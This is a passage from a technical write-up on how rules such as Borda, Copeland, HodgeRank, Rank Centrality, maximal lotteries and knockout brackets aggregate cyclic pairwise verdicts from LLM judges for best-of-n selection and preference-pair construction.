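The ranking depends on how often the judge compares each pair. If it compared A with C twice as often as the other pairs, C would end up above A, because A's loss to C would count twice. A reward model trained on an uneven sample of pairs therefore follows a weighted version of Borda, with weights that depend on how the developer collected the data.

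### HodgeRank and the part of the matrix it leaves out

HodgeRank, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, fits scores by least squares. It starts from a number Y_ij for each pair, such as the margin of i over j, and chooses scores s that minimise

Σ_{i<j} (s_i − s_j − Y_ij)².

Only differences matter, so we can require the scores to add up to zero. Setting the derivative with respect to s_i to zero gives (n − 1)s_i − Σ_{j≠i} s_j = Σ_{j≠i} Y_ij. Because the other scores add up to −s_i, the left side is n·s_i. A margin is 2p_ij − 1, so with Borda score B_i,

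s_i = (1/n) Σ_{j≠i} Y_ij = (2B_i − (n − 1))/n.

On a complete set of margins, HodgeRank scores are Borda scores with a different scale and zero point. In the example, they are 0.150 for A, 0.135 for C, 0.065 for B and −0.350 for D. If HodgeRank used log-odds instead of margins, it would rank candidates by their average log-odds, which gives near-certain wins more weight and can change the order.

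HodgeRank's advantage is that it also measures how badly its scores fit the margins. Jiang and colleagues define the cyclicity ratio as the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared margins. They found a ratio of 0.30 when they ranked six films from Netflix customers' ratings. In the four-candidate example the ratio is 0.61, so the scores account for only about 39% of the sum of squared margins.

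Neither a high ratio nor a large cyclic component proves that there is a cycle. In the example, A, B and D form an ordinary ranking but contribute more to the error than A, B and C, which form a cycle. Jiang and colleagues distinguish intransitivity, which concerns only which candidate wins each comparison, from inconsistency, which concerns whether the sizes of the wins add up.

Borda, HodgeRank and a balanced Bradley–Terry fit give the same scores if every winning probability around a loop changes by the same amount. Suppose we lower each winning probability in the example's cycle by 0.20. A then beats B with probability 0.70, B's chance against C falls to 0.38, and C's chance against A falls to 0.45. A, B and C each lose 0.20 in one comparison and gain 0.20 in another, so their Borda scores stay the same. But the cycle is gone, and A is now a Condorcet winner.

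*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that one way to derive the Bradley–Terry model is to require that the candidates' win totals contain all the information about their strengths. Reversing three results around a loop leaves every total unchanged, so it cannot affect the fitted scores. This is reasonable if cycles are noise, but if they are real preferences, these methods discard them before choosing a winner.

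### Rank Centrality

*Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) scores candidates with a random walk that can start at any candidate. At each step, the walk picks another candidate at random and moves there with the probability that the new candidate beats the current one, and otherwise stays where it is. A candidate's score is the long-run share of time the walk spends on it.

In the example, the shares are 0.326 for A, 0.320 for C, 0.239 for B and 0.116 for D. The order is the same as for Borda, but a win counts for more when the walk often visits the loser. C's win over A therefore counts for more than an equally large win over D.

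If the matrix follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the walk recovers the model's scores. Candidate i, with score r_i, has strength w_i = e^(r_i) and loses to j with probability w_j/(w_i + w_j). When the walk spends time on each candidate in proportion to its strength, the flow from i to j is proportional to w_i w_j/(w_i + w_j). The flow from j to i is the same, so the share of time spent on each candidate stays constant.

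Rank Centrality has a clearer advantage over Borda when the judge compares only some of the pairs. Negahban and colleagues simulated 400 items that followed a Bradley–Terry model and compared each with a random selection of the others. As they repeated each comparison more often, the errors of Rank Centrality and a direct Bradley–Terry fit kept shrinking. Borda scored each item by its share of wins, and its error levelled off above zero because an item that happened to be paired with weak opponents kept a high share.

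### Do the rules choose a Condorcet winner?

If one candidate beats all the others (a Condorcet winner), there is a strong argument for choosing it, even if the rest form a cycle. Copeland, maximin, maximal lotteries and Kemeny all do. Copeland chooses it because no other candidate can have n − 1 wins. Maximin chooses it because its worst result is above ½ and every other candidate's is below ½. The maximal lottery gives it probability 1. The Kemeny order puts it first, since otherwise moving it up one place would remove a contradiction.

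Borda can fail. Suppose X beats both Y and Z with probability 0.51, and Y beats Z with probability 0.90:

| | X | Y | Z | Borda | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| **Y** | 0.49 | – | 0.90 | 1.39 | 0.49 |
| **Z** | 0.49 | 0.10 | – | 0.59 | 0.10 |

X is the Condorcet winner, but Borda picks Y. A balanced Bradley–Terry fit and HodgeRank on margins must also pick Y. Rank Centrality picks Y too, with a share of 0.50 to X's 0.34.

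The failure hardly matters in practice when wins are this narrow, because a developer would need roughly 20,000 queries on a pair to distinguish 0.51 from ½ reliably. But it can also happen with clearer wins. If X beat both rivals with probability 0.60, its Borda score would be 1.20, still below Y's 1.30.

Whether Y is the wrong choice depends on the purpose. Y has the better average result against the other candidates, so it is a good choice for doing well against a typical response from the policy. But Y leads only because the policy happened to sample Z. Without Z, X would have won under every rule.

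Borda and the other rules can disagree only within limits. A Condorcet winner always has an above-average Borda score, because each of its win probabilities is above ½. Jiang and colleagues also cite a theorem by Donald Saari and Vincent Merlin, which shows that the top candidate in the Kemeny order always has a higher Borda score than the bottom one, and that the top Borda candidate always ranks above the bottom Borda candidate in the Kemeny order. Otherwise, the Borda and Kemeny orders can differ in any way.

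### Duplicate responses

When a policy generates several responses to one prompt, two may be nearly identical. Ideally, the near-duplicate would not change which of the other responses wins.

If the policy samples a second copy of A, the two copies tie at 0.50. C's Borda score rises by 0.65, from 1.77 to 2.42, because C beats the copy by as much as it beats A. A's score rises by only 0.50, to 2.30, so C now wins even though the judge's scores for the original pairs have not changed.

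The table shows the winner after adding one exact copy of each candidate. For Copeland, a tie counts as half a win.

| Rule | No copy | Copy of A | Copy of B | Copy of C | Copy of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | A, B, C tie | C | A | B | A, B, C tie |
| Borda | A | C | A | C | B |
| Rank Centrality | A | C | A | C | C |
| Kemeny order | C | C | A | C | C |
| Maximin | C | C | C | C | C |

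Borda is the most sensitive to copies. Even adding a copy of D, which loses to every other candidate, changes the winner. B beats D with probability 0.95, compared with 0.70 for C and 0.55 for A, so each extra copy of D raises B's score the most. A policy can therefore change which good response ranks first by sampling more bad responses of one kind.

Copeland breaks its tie in favour of whichever candidate beats the duplicated one. The Kemeny order changes only when B is duplicated. Ranking C first then contradicts two wins over C, for a penalty of 0.32, while the penalty for ranking A first stays at 0.30. Maximin keeps choosing C because an exact copy doesn't lower any candidate's worst result in this example. Maximin could fail if near-copies of C beat each other decisively in a cycle, but nearly identical responses are unlikely to do so.

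The maximal lottery handles exact copies best. The copies share the original's probability, and the other candidates keep theirs. For instance, two copies of A have a combined probability of 12.7%, and C's probability stays at 63.5%.

A developer who prefers Borda for other reasons can remove near-duplicates before aggregating, or give each group of similar responses the weight of a single response. Both methods require a definition of "similar", and with a strict threshold, some near-copies will still be counted separately.

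### Computing the rules

Copeland, Borda and maximin need only one pass through the matrix. HodgeRank requires solving a least-squares problem, Rank Centrality requires solving a set of linear equations, and the maximal lottery can be found with a standard linear program.

The Kemeny order is harder to compute. Jiang and colleagues note that finding it is NP-hard even with only four voters who each rank all the candidates. No known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of candidates.

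This is no obstacle for the small sets used in selection and training. A computer can check all 40,320 possible orders of eight candidates in a fraction of a second. Sixteen candidates have about 21 trillion orders but only 65,536 subsets, so a program can instead find the best order of each subset, starting with the smallest. For each subset, it tries every member in last place and reuses the best order already found for the rest. Running a language model on the 120 pairs from sixteen candidates takes far more computation than any of these rules.

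### Which noise model favours which rule?

If cycles are noise, the best rule depends on how the errors arise.

The Kemeny order is the most likely ranking if the judge reverses each verdict independently with the same probability e, below ½. If the true ranking contradicts d of the N verdicts, the probability of getting those N verdicts is e^d (1 − e)^(N − d), which is highest when d is lowest. If the judge compares every pair equally often, minimising d is the same as minimising the total margin of the contradicted wins. Negahban and colleagues describe a related case, the Mallows model, in which each observation is a full ranking and is less likely the more pairs it orders differently from the true ranking.

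If errors instead follow the Bradley–Terry model, they are common between close candidates and rare between distant ones. The fit above then gives the most likely scores, so the most likely ranking is the Borda order. In the example, the choice between C and A therefore depends on which noise model the developer believes. Neither model describes the matrix well, because a constant error rate would make every win about equally large and Bradley–Terry probabilities cannot form a cycle.

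Best-of-n selection needs the candidate most likely to be best, which is not always the one at the top of the most likely ranking. Under a constant error rate, we find it by adding up, for each candidate, the probabilities of all rankings that put that candidate first. When verdicts are few and only slightly better than coin flips, each ranking's probability falls almost linearly with the number of verdicts it contradicts. The comparisons among the other candidates then average out, so only a candidate's own results affect its total. The candidate most likely to be best is therefore the Borda winner, even under the noise model that favours Kemeny for the full ranking. With enough verdicts, the most likely ranking dominates the sum, so the Kemeny winner is most likely to be best.

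### Bounds on lost utility

Another argument for a rule is that it never chooses a very bad candidate, even when people disagree. Alipour and Goyal study this in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) for a large population of voters, who could be the annotators behind a reward model. Each voter gives every candidate a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers X to Y with probability σ(β(u_X − u_Y)). A higher β means fewer random errors. The distortion of a rule is the worst-case ratio of the best candidate's average utility to the chosen candidate's average utility.

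Alipour and Goyal prove that Copeland and Borda have the same upper bound on distortion:

β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

With β = 5, this is 5.07, so the chosen candidate always has at least about a fifth of the best candidate's utility. The bound doesn't depend on the number of candidates. Choosing the candidate that the most voters rank first can do much worse, because many similar good candidates split the votes.

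The proof for Copeland relies on a fact about tournament graphs. If the Copeland winner W does not beat the best candidate, it beats some other candidate that does. Otherwise the best candidate would beat W and everyone W beats, and so would have more wins than W. A direct win limits the loss of utility to half the bound above, and Alipour and Goyal show that a win in two steps at most doubles that limit. The bounds are nearly tight, since for large β either rule can have a distortion close to β.

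The maximal lottery has half the upper bound, or 2.53 with β = 5. Alipour and Goyal take this result from earlier work by Gölz and colleagues. They prove that every deterministic rule based on rounded margins has a distortion of at least about 5β/8 when β is large. Their proof uses a cycle of three candidates in which all three rounded margins are equal. One candidate has much lower utility than the best, but the rounded margins are the same whichever candidate it is. A deterministic rule therefore always picks the same candidate, and under some assignment of utilities that candidate is the bad one. A lottery can spread this risk across the candidates. It is not yet known whether a deterministic rule that uses exact margins could match the lottery.

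These bounds assume a population of voters with utilities, and a language model judge may not behave like one. The theory does not cover the four-candidate matrix, because no mixture of rankings could produce it. If a judge changes its criteria from pair to pair, there may be no underlying utility against which to measure a loss.

The argument for the lottery is strongest when a cycle persists after many queries and the developer has no other grounds for choosing. Any fixed choice then has a rival that the judge consistently prefers, while the lottery breaks even against every member of the cycle. But it breaks even only on average over many draws. In the example, a single draw has almost a one-in-four chance of returning B, even though the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.90. If the cycle was only noise, the lottery is also somewhat less accurate, because it sometimes chooses a candidate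 that a good estimate would have ruled out.

The gap between Borda and the lottery can widen when the developer wants a whole policy instead of a single response. Alipour and Goyal report another result by Gölz and colleagues, for policies that must stay close to a starting model. Under this constraint, Borda's distortion can grow exponentially with β, while the lottery's grows only linearly. In the cases behind this result, Borda scores the permitted policies mainly against responses that the starting model rarely produces, while the lottery compares the permitted policies with each other.

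## Which rule does best-of-n selection use, and does it matter?

Published best-of-n procedures compare the candidates one after another, run a knockout bracket, or compare many pairs and turn the results into a count or a score. In the four-candidate example, A, B or C can win, depending on the procedure. In tests on problems with checkable answers, the choice of procedure usually changes accuracy by only a few percentage points. The largest reported difference is 5.7 points, in a chess experiment where counting each candidate's wins across all pairs did better than a knockout.

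### The procedures and their rules

The procedures with the fewest comparisons make n − 1 of them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* compares each candidate in turn with the best so far. A knockout compares candidates in pairs and advances the winners until one remains. Guan and Du use a knockout, as does PairJudge RM, a pairwise reward model for mathematical solutions. *Reward Reasoning Model* offers one with random pairs in every round. In all these procedures, the winner depends on the order or the bracket as well as on the verdicts, so none of them applies Copeland, Borda or any other rule from the previous section.

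Other procedures compare every pair, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tests a selector that picks the candidate with the most wins, which is the Copeland rule. LLM-Blender, a system that chooses among the outputs of several language models, adds up each candidate's pairwise scores from the judge PairRM. This is the Borda rule if the scores are probabilities, but if they are log-odds, near-certain wins count for more. In the example, A comes first with either kind of score, and its summed log-odds are 1.78, against 1.14 for C and 1.07 for B.

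*Reward Reasoning Model* can also turn the results of all pairs into Elo ratings. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, fit a Bradley–Terry model to a random selection of pairs. Their system keeps 20 candidate solutions and repeatedly ranks and rewrites them. In each ranking round, every candidate is compared with 4 random opponents, which takes 40 comparisons. In the final round, each is compared with 10, which takes 100 of the 190 possible comparisons. Zhou and colleagues prefer fitted scores to win rates because win rates overrate candidates that faced weak opponents.

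| Procedure | Rule | Comparisons | n = 8 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each candidate against the best so far | Depends on the order | n − 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Knockout | Depends on the bracket | n − 1 | 7 | 15 |
| All pairs, most wins | Copeland | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |
| All pairs, summed probabilities | Borda | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |
| All pairs, Bradley–Terry fit | Borda | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |
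| Random pairs, m opponents each, Bradley–Terry fit | Roughly Borda | nm/2 | 4m | 8m |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles these numbers.

The three procedures that compare every pair all apply the Copeland rule when each pair gets one verdict, so they leave A, B and C tied. Ma and colleagues break ties by the head-to-head result or the margin, but head-to-head results cannot break this tie because each candidate beats one of the others.

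Elo ratings break such a tie arbitrarily, by the order of the matches. Suppose A, B and C start with equal ratings, and the developer updates the ratings after each match with a step size of 32 points, a common setting in chess. If A beats B, then B beats C, then C beats A, C finishes 0.8 points above its starting rating, B 0.7 above and A 1.5 below. If the match between A and B comes last instead, A finishes first.

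### What a knockout does to the cycle

Four candidates can form three different brackets. If the judge's verdicts follow the arrows in the tournament graph, each bracket produces a different winner:

| First round | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats D, B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C beats D, A beats B | C beats A | C |
| B beats D, C beats A | B beats C | B |

Whichever member of the cycle meets D in the first round wins the bracket, because the other two play each other and that match eliminates the only candidate that could beat it. For example, if A meets D, B eliminates C, which would have beaten A.

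A random bracket therefore chooses A, B and C with probability one third each. This lottery differs from the maximal lottery, which chooses C 63.5% of the time. The judge would prefer A to the random bracket's choice 58% of the time, whereas no candidate beats the maximal lottery's choice more than half the time.

If each verdict is instead a single draw from the probabilities in the matrix, a random bracket returns A 35% of the time, C 33%, B 25% and D 7%, even though D loses to every other candidate on average.

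### Comparing each candidate with the best so far

In sequential comparison, the last of A, B and C to enter always wins. One of the first two has eliminated the other, and in a cycle of three, the remaining candidate beats the survivor. For example, if A and B come first, A beats B and then loses to C. D can enter at any point without changing the result. Shuffling the candidates gives A, B and C an equal chance of winning, but the winner is still random.

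Sequential comparison is also more sensitive than a knockout to a single surprising verdict. Suppose a judge ranks eight candidates consistently, except that the lowest beats the highest. In a knockout, those two can meet only in the first round, because the lowest loses to every other candidate. The highest is eliminated in one in seven random brackets (14%), and the second-highest then wins.

In sequential comparison, the lowest candidate eliminates the best one in 52% of shuffles. This happens whenever the lowest candidate enters after the best one, which is the current winner by then, or when the two are the first pair compared. If the lowest candidate enters last, which happens in one of every eight shuffles, it wins the whole selection.

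Ordinary random errors produce a smaller difference. If the best of eight candidates wins each comparison with probability 0.90, it wins a three-round knockout 73% of the time. In sequential comparison, it must win between one and seven comparisons, depending on when it enters, and it survives 65% of the time on average.

### The winner always comes from the top cycle

Knockouts and sequential comparison do at least guarantee that the winner belongs to the top cycle. Each losing candidate was eliminated by another candidate, which either won overall or was itself eliminated in a later match. Following these eliminations from any loser therefore leads to the winner, and the same steps in reverse form a path of arrows from the winner to that loser. The winner can therefore reach every other candidate, which is what defines membership of the top cycle.

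If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the top cycle, so every bracket and every order selects it. Otherwise the guarantee can be weak. In the example with eight candidates, one surprising verdict puts all eight in the top cycle.

Under sequential comparison, every member of the top cycle wins for some order of entry. For any member X, we can line up all the candidates, starting with X, so that each beats the next. The members of the top cycle come first, following the cycle that runs through them, and the candidates outside it come after. If the candidates enter in reverse order, every newcomer beats the best so far, so X enters last and wins.

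A balanced knockout is more selective. With eight candidates, the winner must win three matches, so a candidate that beats fewer than three others cannot come first.

### Why n − 1 comparisons cannot reveal a cycle

A knockout or a sequential comparison never reveals a cycle, however inconsistent the judge is, because a candidate that loses a match plays no more. In a cycle, every candidate loses one match and wins another. The loser of the cycle's first match would therefore have to win a later one, which it can't do once it has been eliminated.

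In the first bracket above, for example, A beats D, B beats C and A beats B. These verdicts fit the ranking A, B, C, D. The cycle would appear only if the judge compared A with C. A developer who uses a knockout therefore sees no sign that the winner depended on the bracket.

A developer can check whether the winner of a knockout is a Condorcet winner with only a few more comparisons. In a knockout with eight candidates, the winner meets three of the other seven. Comparing it with the remaining four brings the total to 11 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. With sixteen candidates, the total is 26 instead of 120. If the winner beats all the others, it is the Condorcet winner. If it loses once, there is no Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner would have won the knockout.

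### Does the bracket matter in practice?

Guan and Du tested how much the bracket affects their knockout between eight solutions, in which five aspect judges vote on each match. They took mathematics problems from two competitions (AIME and HMMT) and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). In one of their two chess tasks, the model completes a legal move. In the other, it proposes the best move in a position from a grandmaster game, and a chess engine scores the result in pawns.

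The table shows the lowest and highest results across five random bracket draws per problem, and the method's gain over a baseline in which the same kinds of judge approve or reject each solution separately. The first four rows are percentages of correct answers, with gains in percentage points, and the last row is in pawns.

| Task | Gemini-3.1-Pro, five brackets | Gain | GPT-5.2, five brackets | Gain |
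|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 97.3–99.3 | 1.3 | 80.7–84.0 | 4.7 |
| HMMT | 53.8–58.1 | 4.3 | 36.6–40.9 | 3.2 |
| HLE | 49.0–50.3 | 3.3 | 14.3–16.0 | 2.3 |
| Legal chess move | 98.0–99.0 | 1.3 | 68.7–71.3 | 8.0 |
| Best chess move | 0.133–0.206 | 0.11 | 1.982–2.104 | 0.13 |

Guan and Du conclude that the choice of bracket matters little compared with the choice of method. That is clearly true for legal chess moves with GPT-5.2, where scores differ by up to 2.7 points between brackets and the method gains 8.0 points. It is less clear on HMMT, where scores differ by up to 4.3 points between brackets for both models, at least as much as the method gains. HMMT has only 93 problems, so 4.3 points is four problems.

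The averages may also hide changes on individual problems. Two brackets can select different solutions and still have the same accuracy if the gains and losses cancel out or the solutions are equally correct.

### Knockouts, longer tournaments and round robins

On the chess tasks, Guan and Du also tried two longer formats. In double elimination, a candidate is out after two losses. In a Swiss tournament, each round pairs candidates with similar records, and the candidate with the best record after three rounds wins.

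| Format | Matches | Legal move, GPT-5.2 | Legal move, Gemini-3.1-Pro | Best move, GPT-5.2 | Best move, Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 70.00% | 98.67% | 1.982 | 0.166 |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.33% | 99.00% | 1.905 | 0.194 |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.33% | 98.00% | 1.940 | 0.173 |

No format was consistently best, and most of the differences between formats are no larger than the differences between random brackets. Doubling the number of matches improved three of the four results and worsened the fourth.

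A full round robin made a clearer difference. For GPT-5.2's legal moves, Guan and Du ran all 28 matches per problem and chose the solution with the most wins. This got 75.67% of the 300 problems right, 17 more problems than the knockout, which got 70%. None of the five random brackets exceeded 71.3%, so an unlucky bracket does not explain the difference.

A perfect selector would have scored 80%, because the other 20% of problems had no correct solution among the eight. Counting wins therefore recovered more than half of what the knockout missed. Guan and Du read the same figures as evidence that a knockout captures most of the available information. A single unselected answer is right 57.3% of the time, and the knockout does achieve about 70% of the improvement over that baseline that counting wins achieves. It also needs a quarter of the matches, or 70 judge queries per problem instead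 of 280.

The round robin's advantage need not come from cycles, because a round robin also tolerates random errors, while a single wrong verdict can eliminate a candidate from a knockout. On this task, the majority of the five judges preferred the correct solution in 87.9% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. Suppose only one of eight solutions is correct, it wins each match with that probability, and the verdicts are independent. It then wins a knockout 68% of the time. If matches between incorrect solutions are coin flips, the correct solution has the most wins in a round robin at least 75% of the time, because it can usually lose one match and still finish first.

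### How much could a better rule gain?

A selection rule can only help when the candidates include a correct one that the current rule misses. In a separate analysis with sixteen candidates, Guan and Du counted these cases for their knockout:

| Task | Gemini-3.1-Pro, no correct candidate | Gemini-3.1-Pro, missed | GPT-5.2, no correct candidate | GPT-5.2, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.7% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 1.3% |
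| HMMT | 34.4% | 6.5% | 57.0% | 1.1% |
| HLE | 34.3% | 13.7% | 72.0% | 12.7% |
| Legal chess move | 0.3% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 8.7% |

In five of the eight cases, even a perfect rule would gain less than 7 points. On HLE it could gain about 13, but only if the judge's verdicts contained enough information. Guan and Du traced the misses to two recurring causes: narrow votes for the wrong solution, and brackets in which a correct solution met another strong one early. A different tournament format could fix the bracket problem, but fixing the narrow votes would often require a better judge.

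Changing the question put to the judge had a larger effect than changing the tournament format. Guan and Du kept the knockout format but replaced the five aspect judges with five repeated queries about which solution was better overall. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 69.3% on AIME and from 70.0% to 61.7% on legal chess moves.

### Comparisons with other judges

*Reward Reasoning Model* compares a knockout tournament with Elo ratings on mathematics problems, using two sizes of a trained pairwise judge. Another model wrote eight solutions to each problem. Either a single judgment or a majority vote over eight judgments decided each match.

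| Selection method | 7B judge, one verdict | 7B judge, majority of eight | 32B judge, one verdict | 32B judge, majority of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 88.2% | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| Elo ratings | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.3% | 90.5% |

Elo was ahead in all four cases, but by at most 0.3 points. With majority votes, its lead shrank to 0.1 points. We would expect this if the extra matches mainly average out random errors, since voting already removes many of them. A persistent cycle would survive the vote, so the knockout result would still depend on the bracket. But the differences are too small to confirm this explanation.

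Ma and colleagues compared selection methods on competition proofs, which are harder to judge than final answers. The model o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and human experts scored every proof from 0 to 7. Their own grader, also based on o3, scores each proof separately five times using a reference solution and a marking scheme, then takes the median. The proofs it selected averaged 4.14, close to the 4.62 of a perfect selector. Selecting proofs by a knockout tournament or by counting wins over all pairs gave better results than the average proof, but worse results than the grader at every number of candidates. The results for these two pairwise methods appear only in a chart.

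Scoring each proof separately rules out cycles, but this may not be why the grader did better. The marking scheme was important to its advantage, because a version without a marking scheme or reference solution selected much weaker proofs. Avoiding pairwise comparisons can also save computation. The grader needed 80 runs for 16 proofs, fewer than the 120 comparisons in a round robin but more than the 15 in a knockout.

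*OpenDeepThink* suggests that the number of comparisons also limits accuracy. Zhou and colleagues tested their system on 192 programming problems. On the 64 hardest, a random solution from the initial set of 20 was correct 11% of the time, and the one with the highest Bradley–Terry score was correct 23% of the time. A perfect selector would have reached 50%. Each solution had been compared with only four others, which gave little information for finding a rare correct one.

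After two rounds of rewriting, the selected solution was correct for 42% of these problems. This rose to a final 50% after a third round of rewriting and with ten opponents per solution. Zhou and colleagues attribute the 8-point gain to the denser comparisons, but the additional rewriting may have contributed. In a simulation based on ten hard problems, the best use of a fixed budget was to compare each solution with about half of the others.

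### Does repairing the cycles help?

When Gupta and Kumar repaired the cycles in their summary comparisons, agreement with human ratings rose for one judge and fell for another. Their full test ranked eight summarisation systems on coherence using five rules: win rate, a Bradley–Terry fit, Copeland scores, the exact repair, and the Schulze method, which ranks candidates by the strongest chains of wins between them.

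The rules fell into two groups, with identical results within each group:

| Rule | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B | Mistral Small 3.1 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, Bradley–Terry, Copeland | 0.571 | 0.643 | 0.071 | 0.714 |
| Exact repair, Schulze | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.071 | 0.643 |

The figures are Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Eight systems make 28 pairs, so one more or one fewer pair in the right order changes τ by 0.071. Exact repair therefore got one more pair right than win rate for Llama and one fewer for GPT-4o-mini. Win rate and Bradley–Terry gave identical results, as we would expect when the judge compares every pair equally often.

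The choice of judge mattered far more than the choice of rule. With Mistral Small as the judge, the ranking agreed with the human ranking on 15 of 28 pairs, barely better than chance, and no rule could make up for that.

This test is only weak evidence about best-of-n selection. It ranks systems over many documents, so cycles on individual documents have mostly averaged out. A repair can also improve a ranking without changing the top item, which is the only one that matters for selection. A direct test would select one summary per document under each rule and compare the human ratings of the selected summaries, especially on documents where the judge's judgments contain cycles.

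### A guarantee for the candidate with the most wins

In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) prove that counting wins can select a good response even if the judge has no consistent ranking. They assume that every response is either good or bad, as when a program checks a final answer. The judge must be right whenever it compares a good response with a bad one, but its verdicts between two good responses or two bad ones can be arbitrary.

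Suppose there are G good candidates, with G at least 1, and B bad ones. The proof takes two steps:

1. Every good candidate beats all B bad ones, so it has at least B wins.
2. Every bad candidate loses to all the good ones and can beat only the other bad ones, so it has at most B − 1 wins.

The candidate with the most wins is therefore good. If several tie for first place, all of them are good, so any tie-breaker works.

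Cycles are harmless here because the candidates in any cycle have equal value. A cycle with both good and bad candidates would require a bad candidate to beat a good one, which the assumption rules out.

Under the same assumption, a knockout also returns a good candidate. Every good candidate beats every bad one, so the top cycle contains only good candidates, and the winner of any bracket comes from the top cycle. The result therefore doesn't justify comparing every pair, but it does count against Borda, which can still pick a bad candidate. In the previous section's example, Borda picks Y although X beats both Y and Z, so it returns a bad response if only X is good.

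The argument extends to a judge that makes some errors. Suppose each good candidate loses to at most e bad ones, and each bad candidate beats at most e good ones. The good candidates average (G − 1)/2 wins against each other, so at least one of them has B − e + (G − 1)/2 wins or more. No bad candidate has more than B − 1 + e. Counting wins therefore selects a good response if e is less than (G + 1)/4. This guarantee allows one such error per candidate when there are four good candidates, but none when there is only one.

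Hanneke and colleagues combine the result with a method for learning the judge from examples, and they characterise exactly when such learning is possible. If the policy writes a good response at least 20% of the time and the developer wants to select a good one 95% of the time, the resulting theorem requires 19 candidates. Its proof also requires a judge that misjudges a good response against a bad one in no more than about 1 in 6,800 random pairs. Guan and Du's judges were wrong in 8% to 22% of comparisons between a correct and an incorrect solution. Their selections often succeed anyway, because the proof allows for the worst case, in which any single error could ruin the result.

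### Why the measured effects are small

The theorem helps reconcile the experiments with the four-candidate example. Each bracket in the example selects a different winner, but this matters only if A, B and C differ in value. If all three are correct solutions to a mathematics problem, the cycle may reflect differences in style or random errors, and accuracy is the same whichever one wins.

The number of correct candidates also determines how much damage errors do. Consider a random knockout with eight candidates, in which a correct solution beats an incorrect one with probability 0.879, independently in every match:

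| Correct candidates | Chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 4 | 97% |

With four correct candidates, even a perfect rule could improve the result by only 3 points. When two correct solutions meet, one of them always advances, so the developer can still get a correct answer even if the other has an unlucky bracket. Guan and Du give the same explanation for the small effect of the bracket. If none of the candidates is correct, the rule makes no difference.

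The choice of rule should therefore matter most on hard problems that the policy solves only occasionally. GPT-5.2's legal chess move problems are partly of this kind, since a single answer was right 57% of the time and 20% of the problems had no correct candidate. The rules will differ little on benchmarks made up mostly of easy or unsolvable problems, even if they differ a lot on the problems in between.

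### Tasks without a single right answer

The explanation is weaker for open-ended tasks, such as writing an essay or giving advice. Few responses to these tasks are simply right or wrong, so members of a cycle can differ in quality. Hanneke and colleagues leave this case open.

The closest test is Guan and Du's search for the best chess move. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, a single answer averaged 0.018 pawns, and the knockout averaged 0.171 over five brackets. The lowest and highest brackets differed by 0.073 pawns, almost half of the improvement. For GPT-5.2, they differed by 0.122 pawns, about a fifth of the improvement. The bracket can therefore noticeably affect the result when every candidate has its own value, although these ranges also include ordinary noise from only five draws.

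A chess engine provides an independent measure of quality, but for an essay the judge's preferences may be the only measure, and they do not identify a best response when they form a cycle. If B wins because of a favourable bracket draw, selection returns B even though the judge would prefer A to B with probability 0.90. An accuracy benchmark cannot detect this loss. Guan and Du did not test summarisation, long-form writing or code generation, though they expect pairwise selection to be especially useful for these tasks.

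*OpenDeepThink* reports that its system's accuracy on questions from Humanity's Last Exam rose in mathematics, biology and physics, but fell from 75% to 50% in the humanities and social sciences. This drop is based on only eight questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the judge's comparisons are less reliable where correctness is ambiguous. The test covers the whole process of ranking and rewriting, so it cannot show whether another aggregation rule would have done better.

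## What do chosen/rejected pairs and group rewards do with a cycle?

A developer can turn a judge's verdicts into pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, or into a reward for every response in a group. In the four-candidate example, nearly every method trains the policy to avoid D. The effect on A, B and C depends on which pairs the developer keeps, which rule picks the winner and, in online training, which responses the policy currently generates.

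### Building pairs from a set of candidates

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes two common ways to turn n candidates into a training pair. Both use the best candidate as the chosen response. Best-against-worst rejects the worst candidate, while best-against-random rejects one of the others, picked with equal probability. A developer can also keep all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each labelled with the judge's verdict.

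In the example, best-against-worst always rejects D, because Copeland, Borda, maximin and Kemeny all put it last. The chosen response is A under Borda, C under maximin or Kemeny, and can be A, B or C after a knockout. The judge prefers the chosen response to D in every case, but the pair doesn't record how A, B and C compare. Borda produces the least certain pair, since A beats D with probability only 0.55.

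Best-against-random pairs can contradict the judge. Every response in the cycle loses to another, so whichever one the developer calls best, there is a one-in-three chance that the rejected response is the one that beats it. If the developer picks A as best and C is randomly drawn as the rejected response, training raises A relative to C, although the judge prefers C with probability 0.65.

### Direct preference optimization

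The developer can use the pairs to train a reward model, or train the policy on them directly with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, DPO minimises

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] ).

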